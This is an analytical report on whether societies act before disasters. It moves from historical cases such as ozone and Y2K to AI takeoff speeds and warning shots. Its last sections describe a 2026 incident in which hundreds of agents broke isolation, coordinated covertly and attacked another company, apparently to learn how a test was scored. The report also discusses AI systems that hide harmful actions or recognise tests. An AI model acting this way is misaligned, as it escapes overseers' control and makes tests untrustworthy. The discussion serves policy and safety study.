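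The US government asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. Rabin's *Ozone Depletion Revisited* reports that the first findings came in 1976–77. In March 1978, three federal agencies ordered an end to most CFC aerosols, but many manufacturers had already switched to other gases or to pumps. The US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that aerosols released 511 million pounds of fluorocarbons in 1973 but only about 300 million in 1977. Emissions from aerosols thus fell by about 41% before the ban took effect, in response to a danger that had been calculated but not yet observed.

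CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners than in spray cans. The agency expected to decide within about a year whether to control those uses, but the United States did not commit to deep cuts in total production until it signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

British scientists had reported the ozone hole before countries signed the Montreal Protocol. At their Antarctic station, ozone levels in early spring were about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Nevertheless, Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, said in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that the treaty had rested on unproven theory. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

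Maxwell (1997) gives the ozone hole a larger role than Benedick does, arguing that its political impact shaped the Montreal Protocol, along with the threat of US regulation and the commercial interests of DuPont, the largest CFC producer. Both accounts could be right, because the hole could frighten politicians into acting before scientists agreed on its cause. Benedick also had a personal reason to present the treaty as a triumph of foresight. The negotiations began only in late 1986, after the hole was discovered, so we can't know what they would have achieved without the discovery.

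The measures became stronger as the evidence did. The United States banned most CFC sprays on theory alone. After the discovery of the ozone hole, it and 22 other countries agreed in 1987 to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). In March 1988, an international panel showed that CFCs were to blame for the hole and that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Governments later extended the controls from 8 chemicals to more than 90 and phased out the original CFCs. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement only a partial solution that later developments transformed.

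Better substitutes had also made action easier long before the treaty, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. The ozone case is therefore good evidence that governments can start early, but weaker evidence that they will pay the full cost of prevention before they have proof.

Starting early mattered because ozone loss did not grow in proportion to chlorine. Benedick reports that chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, without any visible effect on ozone. Beyond that level, springtime ozone collapsed. He adds that satellite computers had discarded the first signs as errors because the readings were so low. CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, so even an immediate ban could not have closed the hole quickly.

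### An experiment, an image and a deadline

Biologists paused some work on recombinant DNA before it had caused any known harm. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in laboratory rodents, and a colleague objected that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and other leading biologists asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain kinds of work, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar to agree on conditions for resuming it. The US government issued safety rules for federally funded laboratories in 1976.

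The biologists at Asilomar acted before seeing any harm, but the danger was not remote. *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, classes the threat they addressed as one that could have struck immediately. The biologists could name the experiment that worried them and choose not to do it. Many of them knew each other and depended on the same funders, and a pause did little more than delay their work. Later tests suggested that the risk was much smaller than they had feared, and officials relaxed the rules from the late 1970s.

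Astronomers had a harder task, because no large asteroid had struck the Earth in recorded history. In 1980 a group of scientists proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs, and in 1992 a NASA working group recommended a systematic search for objects that might hit the Earth. In July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter, and astronomers photographed the dark scars they left, some larger than the Earth. That same month a congressional committee asked NASA for a plan, and in 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years.

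The Jupiter impacts let people watch this kind of disaster happen on another planet. A near miss can make people feel safer, but a scar the size of a planet is hard to find reassuring. Still, the campaign for a search had started before 1994, so the pictures may only have sped it up. The search was also cheap by government standards, and no industry stood to lose from it.

The date of the year-2000 bug was known in advance, because many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had warned of this since the 1970s, but most organisations did most of their repairs in the late 1990s. By then they had plenty of evidence. An engineer could set a test computer's clock forward and watch it fail, and some shop tills were already rejecting credit cards that expired in 2000. Organisations also had a direct interest in making the repairs,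 since a bank that ignored the problem would have harmed itself.

In each of these cases, people acted before the main harm, but they had something that others could check, such as a chemical theory, a proposed experiment, a photograph or a date on a calendar. The claim that societies need visible evidence is therefore too strong if "evidence" means casualties. If it includes any calculation that persuades experts, the claim is almost impossible to disprove, because nobody takes expensive precautions for no reason. A more useful question is how much people will give up at each level of evidence. A theory persuaded Americans to give up most CFC sprays, but they needed more evidence before they replaced the chemicals in their refrigerators.

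### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the year 2000 computer bug. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated the problem. This is an example of the *preparedness paradox*, in which successful prevention leaves little visible harm and so makes people think that the danger was never serious.

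The sceptics' one good argument was that some countries that had spent much less on the year 2000 problem, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries depended less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already repaired. The fault was real, and in Sheffield, England, a hospital computer that had not been properly fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, giving more than 150 of them wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

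The ozone treaty met similar doubts. Ten years after governments signed it, Ellsaesser (1997), in *Why the U.S. Should Withdraw from the Montreal Protocol*, called the science uncertain and suggested that extra ultraviolet light might improve public health by helping people make vitamin D. That argument would have been harder to make during an epidemic of skin cancer. But scientists had measured the loss of ozone as it happened, so they could answer such doubts with observations as well as forecasts.

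The paradox makes it hard to count how often societies act in time. Suppose experts warn of 100 disasters, of which 40 are real dangers. People prevent 30 of the 40, and the other 10 happen. A pessimist who studies only the disasters that happened finds 10 failures and no successes. An optimist who credits human effort whenever a predicted disaster does not happen finds a success rate of 90%. The true rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, but calculating it requires knowing which of the 90 disasters that did not happen had been real dangers.

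Schubert's examples have this problem. One commenter on his post asked how many of the supposedly averted disasters would have happened without action, and another called for a representative sample of predictions. The four cases above are not a representative sample either. Ozone depletion is the clearest example of an averted disaster. The year-2000 repairs prevented some disruption, though nobody knows how much. Asilomar may have been a sensible response to a false alarm, and the asteroid search has so far mostly shown that no large object is on course to hit Earth.

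People who prepared for something that never happened are also less likely to be remembered than people whose foresight proved right. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Can we know what to do about AI*, the researcher Carl Shulman listed possible cases of people who had looked ten or more years ahead and acted on what they expected. He noted that many of them were known because of their prescience or impact.

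AI Impacts tried a more systematic search, in which a researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 possible cases and scored them from 0 to 10 for how closely they resembled early work on AI risk. The ideal case was an effort to solve a severe, complex problem decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether the work was succeeding. The researcher found no clear example. The average score was 5.6. The year-2000 bug scored 5.76, and Asilomar, which the group included for comparison, scored 5.70. The survey did not cover ozone or asteroids.

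The physicist Leó Szilárd, another comparison case, had the highest score, 7.24. In 1933 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and he later tried to stop other physicists from publishing work that could help Germany build a bomb. MIRI (2015), a research institute concerned with AI risk, released Grace's 72-page study of his efforts. Among the new cases, antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11, because Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would produce resistant microbes.

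The scores are rough. How early people acted and how little feedback they had account for 30 of the 44 points of weight, so a different weighting could change the ranking. The high estimate for each case was on average 80% above the low one. People nearly always had some feedback, even where the researcher had expected none. Swiss military planners, for instance, could prepare for an invasion by watching other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be common, in which case people working on AI should expect some too, or that AI may be an unusual danger that leaves no room for trial and error.

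### Leaders who are in danger too

In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that people who expect governments to wait for a disaster are comparing AI with the wrong dangers. Politicians could usually risk waiting for an oil spill or a terrorist attack before acting because their own lives were not clearly at stake. But a single AI disaster could kill everyone, including them, and it might happen without a smaller one first. He thinks that if leaders understand this, they will treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

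His best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had set one off. In 1940 two physicists in Britain calculated that a few pounds of uranium might be enough for a bomb, and the British government began to investigate. The United States was spending heavily on its own project well before the first test in July 1945.

However, both governments responded by trying to build the bomb, partly because they feared Germany would get there first. Szilárd had helped draft the 1939 letter that alerted President Roosevelt. After the war, as Krueger notes, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. By the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons. Leaders understood the danger to themselves but did not end the rivalry, and rivalry is one of the conditions under which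 Schubert expects people to sleepwalk.

A president who becomes convinced that AI could decide his country's survival might therefore speed up its development. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Krueger's argument works best if leaders believe that AI would escape everyone's control, including their own. Unlike a bomb, which a country can use to threaten others, an uncontrollable system would be no use to the country that built it.

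Leaders would also have to believe that AI threatens them personally before they see it happen. Krueger says that over more than 15 years he has seen more and more people become concerned, especially since the start of 2026. But he runs Evitable, a non-profit that tries to alert society to the risks of AI, so the people he meets may not be typical. COVID-19 also threatened politicians personally, yet Britain's government hesitated over a lockdown, and a few weeks later the prime minister was in intensive care.

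A commenter on Krueger's post doubts that leaders will become alarmed through reasoning. The commenter argues that people's beliefs are largely emotional and change when something visceral happens, while people learn less easily from history and least easily from abstract predictions. The commenter suggests that detailed scenarios, short films or even a video game could provide the visceral experience without a real disaster.

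Some politicians already seem to worry about the dangers of AI. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes one who refused to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws, partly because she did not want to vote for "the development of skynet", the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. She also objected that the ban would take power away from the states.

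President Reagan already had access to official assessments of nuclear war when he watched *The Day After* in October 1983. He wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. He had disliked nuclear weapons long before the film, and the treaty also required a new Soviet leader willing to negotiate, so the film's influence on the treaty cannot be measured.

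## How the speed and smoothness of AI development change the response

An AI takeoff can vary in how long it lasts, whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps, and how much of it the public can see. None of these properties follows from the others. A river can take a week to flood a town but rise in surges, mostly at night when people are asleep. Similarly, a slow takeoff may not be smooth or visible, though people who hear the word "slow" may assume it will be both.

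*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares smooth but rapid progress to Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart barely differ in height but the slope is still dangerously steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. In the model, significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

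Davidson estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do a fifth of jobs to being able to do all of them. In his central case, the second level requires about 3,000 times as much effective computing power as the first, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. If effective computing power grows about 20-fold a year, the transition takes a little under three years. His more extreme assumptions give half a year or 16 years, with no sudden jump in either case.

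### Two pictures of takeoff

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that version would already have enormous effects. By the time the most dangerous systems arrived, the world would be in visible upheaval and, he wrote, "probably everyone is already freaking out". On this view the public would get plenty of warning, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still saw about a one in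 three chance of a fast takeoff.

The public would get almost no warning under the older view of AI development that Yudkowsky set out in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which began in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their predictions, quotes him as expecting one AI to pull far ahead of everything else within "weeks or hours". The AI might be a "brain in a box in a basement" that improved its own design. Yudkowsky thought a mind about as clever as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, so its makers would not need to buy large amounts of hardware that somebody might notice.

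A sudden jump in AI ability would come from feedback, with each improvement helping to produce the next, as Sotala explains in *AI-Foom Debate Summary*. Suppose a team makes one of its tools 50% better. If the tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team becomes only 2.5% better, which may be too little to help it find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the team becomes 25% better, and the next improvement may follow quickly. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could do the thinking in AI research would be a tool of the second kind. Hanson replied that economies already contain many such feedback loops and that no single group had used one to take over the world. He expected innovations to spread among many companies and countries, which would make the change easier to see.

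Yudkowsky responded to Christiano in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that every powerful technology has forerunners, but doubted that they give useful warning. He wrote that an almost critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one by only an hour, and that people don't necessarily read about an attack a tenth the size of September 11 a year before the real one. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

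Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether an AI system with most of the ability of a more advanced one would have most of its effect. Yudkowsky's main example is the chimpanzee, whose brain shares perhaps 95% of the human brain's design but which has far less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies try to make every product useful. This is a good reason to expect weaker systems to matter economically, but their effects may not look like a warning, because a useful product can reassure people.

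Developments since 2008 have made it less likely that an AI in someone's basement could become powerful before anyone else noticed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Yudkowsky was wrong to expect clever algorithms to matter much more than computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the current era of AI in 2012, owed much of its success to graphics chips that let its makers train a larger network. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in training doubled about every six months. An AI that needs more hardware to become more capable has to rent, buy or steal it, which takes time and gives other people a chance to notice.

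But a hardware supplier may not know what its hardware is being used for. In a comment on *Hinges and crises* (Kulveit and technicalities, 2022), Gwern Branwen recalled using a Google programme that gave researchers free access to its AI chips. He and a colleague trained a language model on the ordinary processors attached to the chips. Google's records showed the chips as idle, and its staff could not work out why anyone was occupying them. Today's largest training runs are much harder to hide than that small project, but someone who sees a large data centre still may not know what the AI inside it can do.

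### Slow growth that looks sudden

Even a takeoff that meets Christiano's definition might surprise most people. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI output triples every year and that AI can perfectly replace human workers, so total output is the sum of what people and AI produce. The table applies these assumptions to an economy in which human output grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth since the previous year |
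|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the first four years and then doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But AI produces only about a tenth of the total in year 2. A government that waited until AI produced a quarter of it would start work in year 3, a year before AI produced as much as people did.

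Economic output may be an even later sign. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that testing and approval took up most of the time after that. An AI that designed one in an hour would therefore barely change how soon patients received it. If regulation and habit delay the use of AI in the wider economy, growth can stay ordinary while the technology advances quickly. People who want early warning would do better to measure what AI systems can do.

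### How much time a sign gives

A simple model shows how lead time, the period from the first recognisable sign to the last chance to act, depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the danger doubles every *D* months, and the first sign that the public could recognise appears when the danger has reached a fraction *f* of the level at which it is too late to act. The danger then has log₂(1/*f*) doublings left, so:

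lead time = *D* × log₂(1/*f*)

If the sign appears at a sixteenth of the critical level, four doublings remain. The table uses doubling times of seven months, four months and 89 days. The longest and shortest are from the comparison with COVID-19 and are based on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. Four months is added as an intermediate value.

| Doubling time | Sign at 1/4 of the critical level | Sign at 1/16 | Sign at 1/64 |
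|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 28 months | 42 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 89 days | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

A law prepared as thoroughly as the Oil Pollution Act might pass within 28 months, and perhaps within 16. An international agreement would probably take longer, since the Pandemic Agreement took more than three years to negotiate. Only the longest lead time in the table would allow a negotiation of that length.

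Treating task length as a measure of danger is an assumption that METR's measurements do not establish. An AI that can complete two-hour tasks isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that can complete only one-hour tasks. The danger may depend on whether an AI has a few particular abilities, such as hiding its actions or copying itself to other computers, and these could appear early, late or all at once. The critical level is also unknown, so nobody can say what fraction of it AI has reached.

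The doubling time may also shrink if AI helps build better AI. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Four doublings then take about 21 months instead of 28. A government that planned around the initial pace would run out of time about seven months earlier than it expected.

The formula also helps compare ways to prepare. Better monitoring that catches a sign at half the previous level of danger adds one doubling time to the lead time, which is seven months when *D* is seven but only four when *D* is four. A draft law that saves a legislature ten months of work does so at any speed of progress, so drafting laws in advance becomes more valuable relative to monitoring as progress speeds up. Kulveit and technicalities recommend having a policy proposal "in the drawer", along with a team of experts who can advise and contacts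 who will listen.

An alarmed society may also work faster than usual. During the pandemic, governments adopted measures that had seemed politically impossible, and large numbers of scientists switched to a subject that few had studied. Kulveit and technicalities think the same could happen with AI if the crisis lasts weeks or years, governments have some role in it, the danger is at least partly visible and the public is involved. They expect the lessons of COVID-19 to be much less useful if an AI becomes uncontrollable within hours, which would leave even an alarmed society no time to organise an emergency effort.

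### Why slower is not always safer

A longer doubling time gives a longer lead time, but people also need to notice what is happening. If they take *k* doublings to recognise the first sign for what it is, the time left for deciding and acting is:

*D* × [log₂(1/*f*) − *k*]

Suppose a warning sign appears when AI is at a sixteenth of the critical level, four doublings away. If each doubling takes four months and people need one doubling to recognise the danger, they have 12 months left to act. If progress is three times slower and they still need one doubling, they have 36 months. But if the slower change is less noticeable and they need three doublings, they have 12 months, and if they need three and a half, they have only six. Slower progress therefore leaves less time to act only if recognition slows by a larger factor than progress does.

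During a slow takeoff, people could be slow to recognise the danger, partly because those who compare each year with the one before may see the same modest change each time. Hospitals, banks and armies would also have time to come to depend on AI, so restraint would be harder for them by the time they recognised the danger.

Other effects of a slow takeoff make recognition easier. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* predicts that once AI approaches human ability at most tasks and costs no more, people will mainly keep jobs that AI has not mastered or that customers prefer a human to do. Mass unemployment has often led to unrest, and some observers link the Arab Spring to youth unemployment. A takeoff lasting days would end before anyone lost a job, but one lasting years might give millions of people a personal reason to demand action, although they might demand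 benefits or protected jobs rather than safer AI.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. This is plausible for technical research, because scientists learn more about dangerous systems from similar ones than from theory, and for politics, because voters can by then see and use the systems. The essay's controversial conclusion is that we should trade time before takeoff for time during it, so starting earlier could be safer if it made takeoff slower.

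The trade is risky because society would give up years of preparation it is certain to have for extra years later that it may not get. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how people would have used the earlier years. If they would have ignored the subject until takeoff began, they would lose little.

### Would visible jumps help?

If smooth progress delays recognition and abrupt progress leaves no time, the conditions for public action might be best when progress is slow overall but has occasional jumps that everyone notices. This is a conjecture that no experiment seems to have tested for AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the nearest published argument, but it argues for progress that is continuous as well as slow.

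Under the formula, a sudden jump in danger helps if it speeds up recognition by more than it shortens the lead time. In the earlier example, the danger doubles every seven months and the first sign appears at a sixteenth of the critical level, which gives a lead time of 28 months. If progress is smooth and people take 20 months to recognise the danger, they have eight months left. If the danger instead suddenly doubles soon after the first sign, the lead time falls by seven months. But if the jump is so striking that people recognise the danger within three months, they have 18 months left instead of eight. A 16-fold jump would bring the danger to the critical level at once and leave no time to respond.

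Some evidence from outside AI supports the conjecture. People rated the effect of climate change higher when they saw the lake graphs, which seemed to show a sudden break. American homeowners bought more flood insurance after a flood, but the effect wore off within nine years, so jumps might have to recur to have a lasting effect. However, NASA's engineers saw irregular and sometimes severe damage to the shuttle's seals for years and learned to accept it, so people who see a jump do no harm may conclude that jumps are harmless.

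Public awareness can also jump while the technology advances smoothly. A company may improve its systems gradually for years and then release a product that shows millions of people the result within weeks, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2022. Such a release need not make AI more dangerous, so it can speed up recognition of the risks without using up lead time. Regular public demonstrations of what the latest systems can do might have a similar effect, as long as people did not get used to them.

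To test the conjecture, researchers could show randomly chosen groups the same total improvement in an AI system over several months, some in small weekly steps and others in three large ones. They could then compare the groups' support for particular rules, and check a year later how much of any difference remained.

### Signs that stay hidden

All these calculations assume that a sign appears before the critical level. It may not, even in a slow takeoff, for three reasons.

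A capable system might behave well because people are watching. In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that can hide all of its harmful actions from its operators. An earlier system may be able to hide 95% of them. He expects the earlier system to do nothing suspicious, since its operators would probably catch it, and the later one to take harmful actions. A still weaker system may simply please its operators by avoiding whatever they dislike. The ability to deceive may therefore grow smoothly while observable behaviour stays good until it is too late.

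Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if a deceptive system can recognise the test. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being deceptive. A safe system passes a test 99% of the time, and a deceptive one that recognises the test passes 98% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the system is deceptive falls only to 9.9%. Testers would learn more from a test that the system could not distinguish from ordinary use, or from examining its internal workings. Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the weaker system judges its own chances well. A system that overestimates its ability to hide its deception would reveal it.

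Secrecy inside companies can hide warning signs too. Developers may use their strongest models in their own research before releasing them. If a sign becomes visible only on release, a six-month delay shortens the public's lead time by six months. If danger doubles every four months and the sign appears at a sixteenth of the critical level, the public would have 10 months to respond instead of 16. At release, the company would already be using a model almost three times as dangerous as the one it was releasing.

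AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues against developing AGI in secret. Its author used to worry that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. The essay compares secret AI development with the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Secrecy about AI could likewise hide the danger from the voters and legislators who might restrain development, while rival governments find out. Some details, such as how to build a weapon, are better kept secret, but a company can report how capable and how controllable its systems are without revealing those details.

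The third possibility is that harm builds up without any event that people could recognise as a disaster. In a comment on *Hinges and crises*, Jan Kulveit described companies handing over more and more of their decisions to AI systems that are at first only slightly better than human managers. In his scenario, no company gains a decisive advantage, and everything speeds up continuously. Organisations grow more powerful while depending less on human minds and owners.

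Kulveit and others developed this idea in the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI can do these things, institutions have less reason to consider what people want, even if no AI rebels. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock.

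A danger of this kind has no obvious critical level, so it is hard to say when lead time ends. Each step may also be popular. A firm that replaces its managers with a cheaper and better system has done nothing alarming, and its customers may be pleased. Worse, the process makes it harder for people to respond, because workers who could once have gone on strike have less power if nobody needs their labour. People might therefore recognise the danger only after losing much of their ability to act on it.

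A gradual loss of human influence to AI might still provoke a public response. People could vote against it for as long as elections mattered, and they tend to resent losing jobs and influence even when nobody calls it a catastrophe. The loss would also take years and show up in statistics, such as the share of income that goes to workers or the share of official decisions that a human can overturn. Governments could agree in advance on limits for these figures. But someone would have to monitor them, because no explosion or outbreak would draw attention to the change.

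### Whether dangerous AI gives warning shots

Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." An AI clever enough to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop, so any disaster that people survive would almost certainly involve a much weaker system. Developers could then blame the disaster on that system's weakness. For instance, if a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, the chatbot's developer might argue that a more intelligent one would have seen through the trick.

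Sceptics of this view accept that a superintelligence might give no warning, but think that weaker systems will give one first. AI systems with bad judgement may steal money, threaten their users or try to escape when they have no real chance of success. If many such systems exist, people will notice the most reckless ones first. Suppose each of 50 systems has a 5% chance of making a premature attempt to escape human control that people detect. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one detected attempt is about 92%.

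The decisions may be far from independent, however. If all 50 are copies of one model with the same training, they may misjudge the situation together or not at all, and the chance that any of them does could be close to 5%. A world with many different developers should therefore produce more warning shots than one in which a single company leads, but it would also be harder to coordinate those developers after a warning.

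Another objection is that there may be only a narrow range of ability between AI too weak to frighten anyone and AI strong enough to take over. How narrow it is depends on what would frighten people. Few systems are likely to be able to nearly take over a country without being able to succeed soon afterwards, so a warning shot on that scale may never come. But an AI could kill people or steal a great deal of money long before it could attempt a takeover on that scale. A takeoff that lasts years would keep systems in this range for longer, while one that lasts hours might pass through it before the public heard of any incident.

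Even frequent early failures could stop giving useful warnings. Developers who see an AI steal or threaten will train it not to, starting with the most obvious faults. Any system that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed would survive this process. Incidents would then become rarer, either because AI had become safer or because the remaining unsafe systems were waiting until they could succeed. If the public took the decline as proof of safety, it would become less worried at the time caution was most needed.

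Yudkowsky and Soares also question how much anyone would learn from a warning shot. In 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. NASA changed the design, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually can't trace the cause this way. Instead, they retrain the system until the behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the poison.

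This is a strong argument against relying on accidents to teach developers how to build safe AI. It is a weaker argument that accidents can't lead to effective public action, because a government can stop an activity without understanding exactly why it is dangerous.

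## What evidence about AI did to opinion and policy, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, people saw two very different kinds of evidence about AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people could try the technology, but it did no large-scale harm. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another company's computers. Governments did a good deal in 2023, although some of it did not last. In the first three months after the 2026 attack, the most prominent result was a voluntary agreement. If governments always waited for harm, they would have done little in 2023 and much more in 2026.

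### Alarm without a disaster

The first calls for action came soon after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. In May, leading researchers and company executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

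Governments responded within the year. In July, seven AI companies promised the White House that outside experts would test their systems before release. On 30 October, 334 days after ChatGPT came out, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Two days later Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

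Public opinion moved at about the same time. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years, which included the release of ChatGPT. In Britain, YouGov (2023), which had been asking the question for six years, reported a sudden 10-point increase in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival.

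Some of this concern then faded. In spring 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The pollsters worried that asking about the proposed pause first had influenced the answers, but they got almost the same result after changing the survey. Even then, AI ranked only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. By the end of 2024, the figure had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing website. This looks like the decline in Downs's issue-attention cycle, but YouGov (2025) found that concern rose again after March 2025.

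President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. He had issued it without a vote in Congress, so President Trump was able to revoke it on the day he took office in January 2025. The safety institutes that the British and American governments had set up in 2023 survived, though both governments later dropped "safety" from the institutes' names.

The response to ChatGPT is good evidence that governments can act on AI without a disaster, but weaker evidence that they will give up much to do so. Under the order, the government mainly asked companies for information, and the pause proposed in the first letter never happened.

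### From the attack to the accord

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. According to METR's report on the incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, neither company knew at first what had happened.

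| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish a letter | 15 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 44 |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development | 61 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 78 |

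The accord came 78 days after the attack ended, 75 days after the public first heard of it, and 34 days after the investigators explained it. That is fast for a government, but little in the accord could be enforced. The companies agreed to safety principles that included working with independent auditors, and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that fails to comply. Seven companies had made similar promises in 2023, before any such attack.

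It is also unclear how much the attack contributed to the accord. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace after current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) credits those warnings with prompting him. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed with him, which fits the idea from threshold models that some people will act only after someone else has. The White House had its own reason to be seen acting, because congressional elections were five weeks away.

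The attack may have mattered indirectly, by making the employees' warnings easier to believe. To test this, a historian would need to know whether the employees, and later the executives, changed their minds after July or had held the same views for years. Someone who had wanted to slow down since 2023 might have used the attack as a chance to speak up without learning much from it.

### What the attack showed

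People who agree on the facts of the attack can still disagree about its lesson. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about threats to humanity, published an account that attributed the attack to human failure. There is a strong case for this reading, because OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task and its staff were responsible for keeping them inside the test. On this reading, the attack is better evidence about how the staff ran the test than about the agents.

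The comparison with arrows is incomplete, though, because the agents organised themselves. Hundreds of them took part in the attack, which went on for up to three days, and they communicated through a channel that nobody had set up for them. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents pursued something other than what their makers wanted and crossed a boundary to get it, though this was far from an attempt to take over the world.

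Both readings can be true, just as a faulty seal and a complacent organisation both contributed to the Challenger space shuttle accident. But the two readings lead to different remedies. If the problem was careless testing, better isolation might be enough. If agents this capable tend to look for ways around their limits, better isolation will help only until a more capable system gets through it. Researchers could learn more by giving similar agents ordinary office tasks in a secure copy of the internet. If the agents stayed within bounds unless told to hack, that would strengthen the human-failure account.

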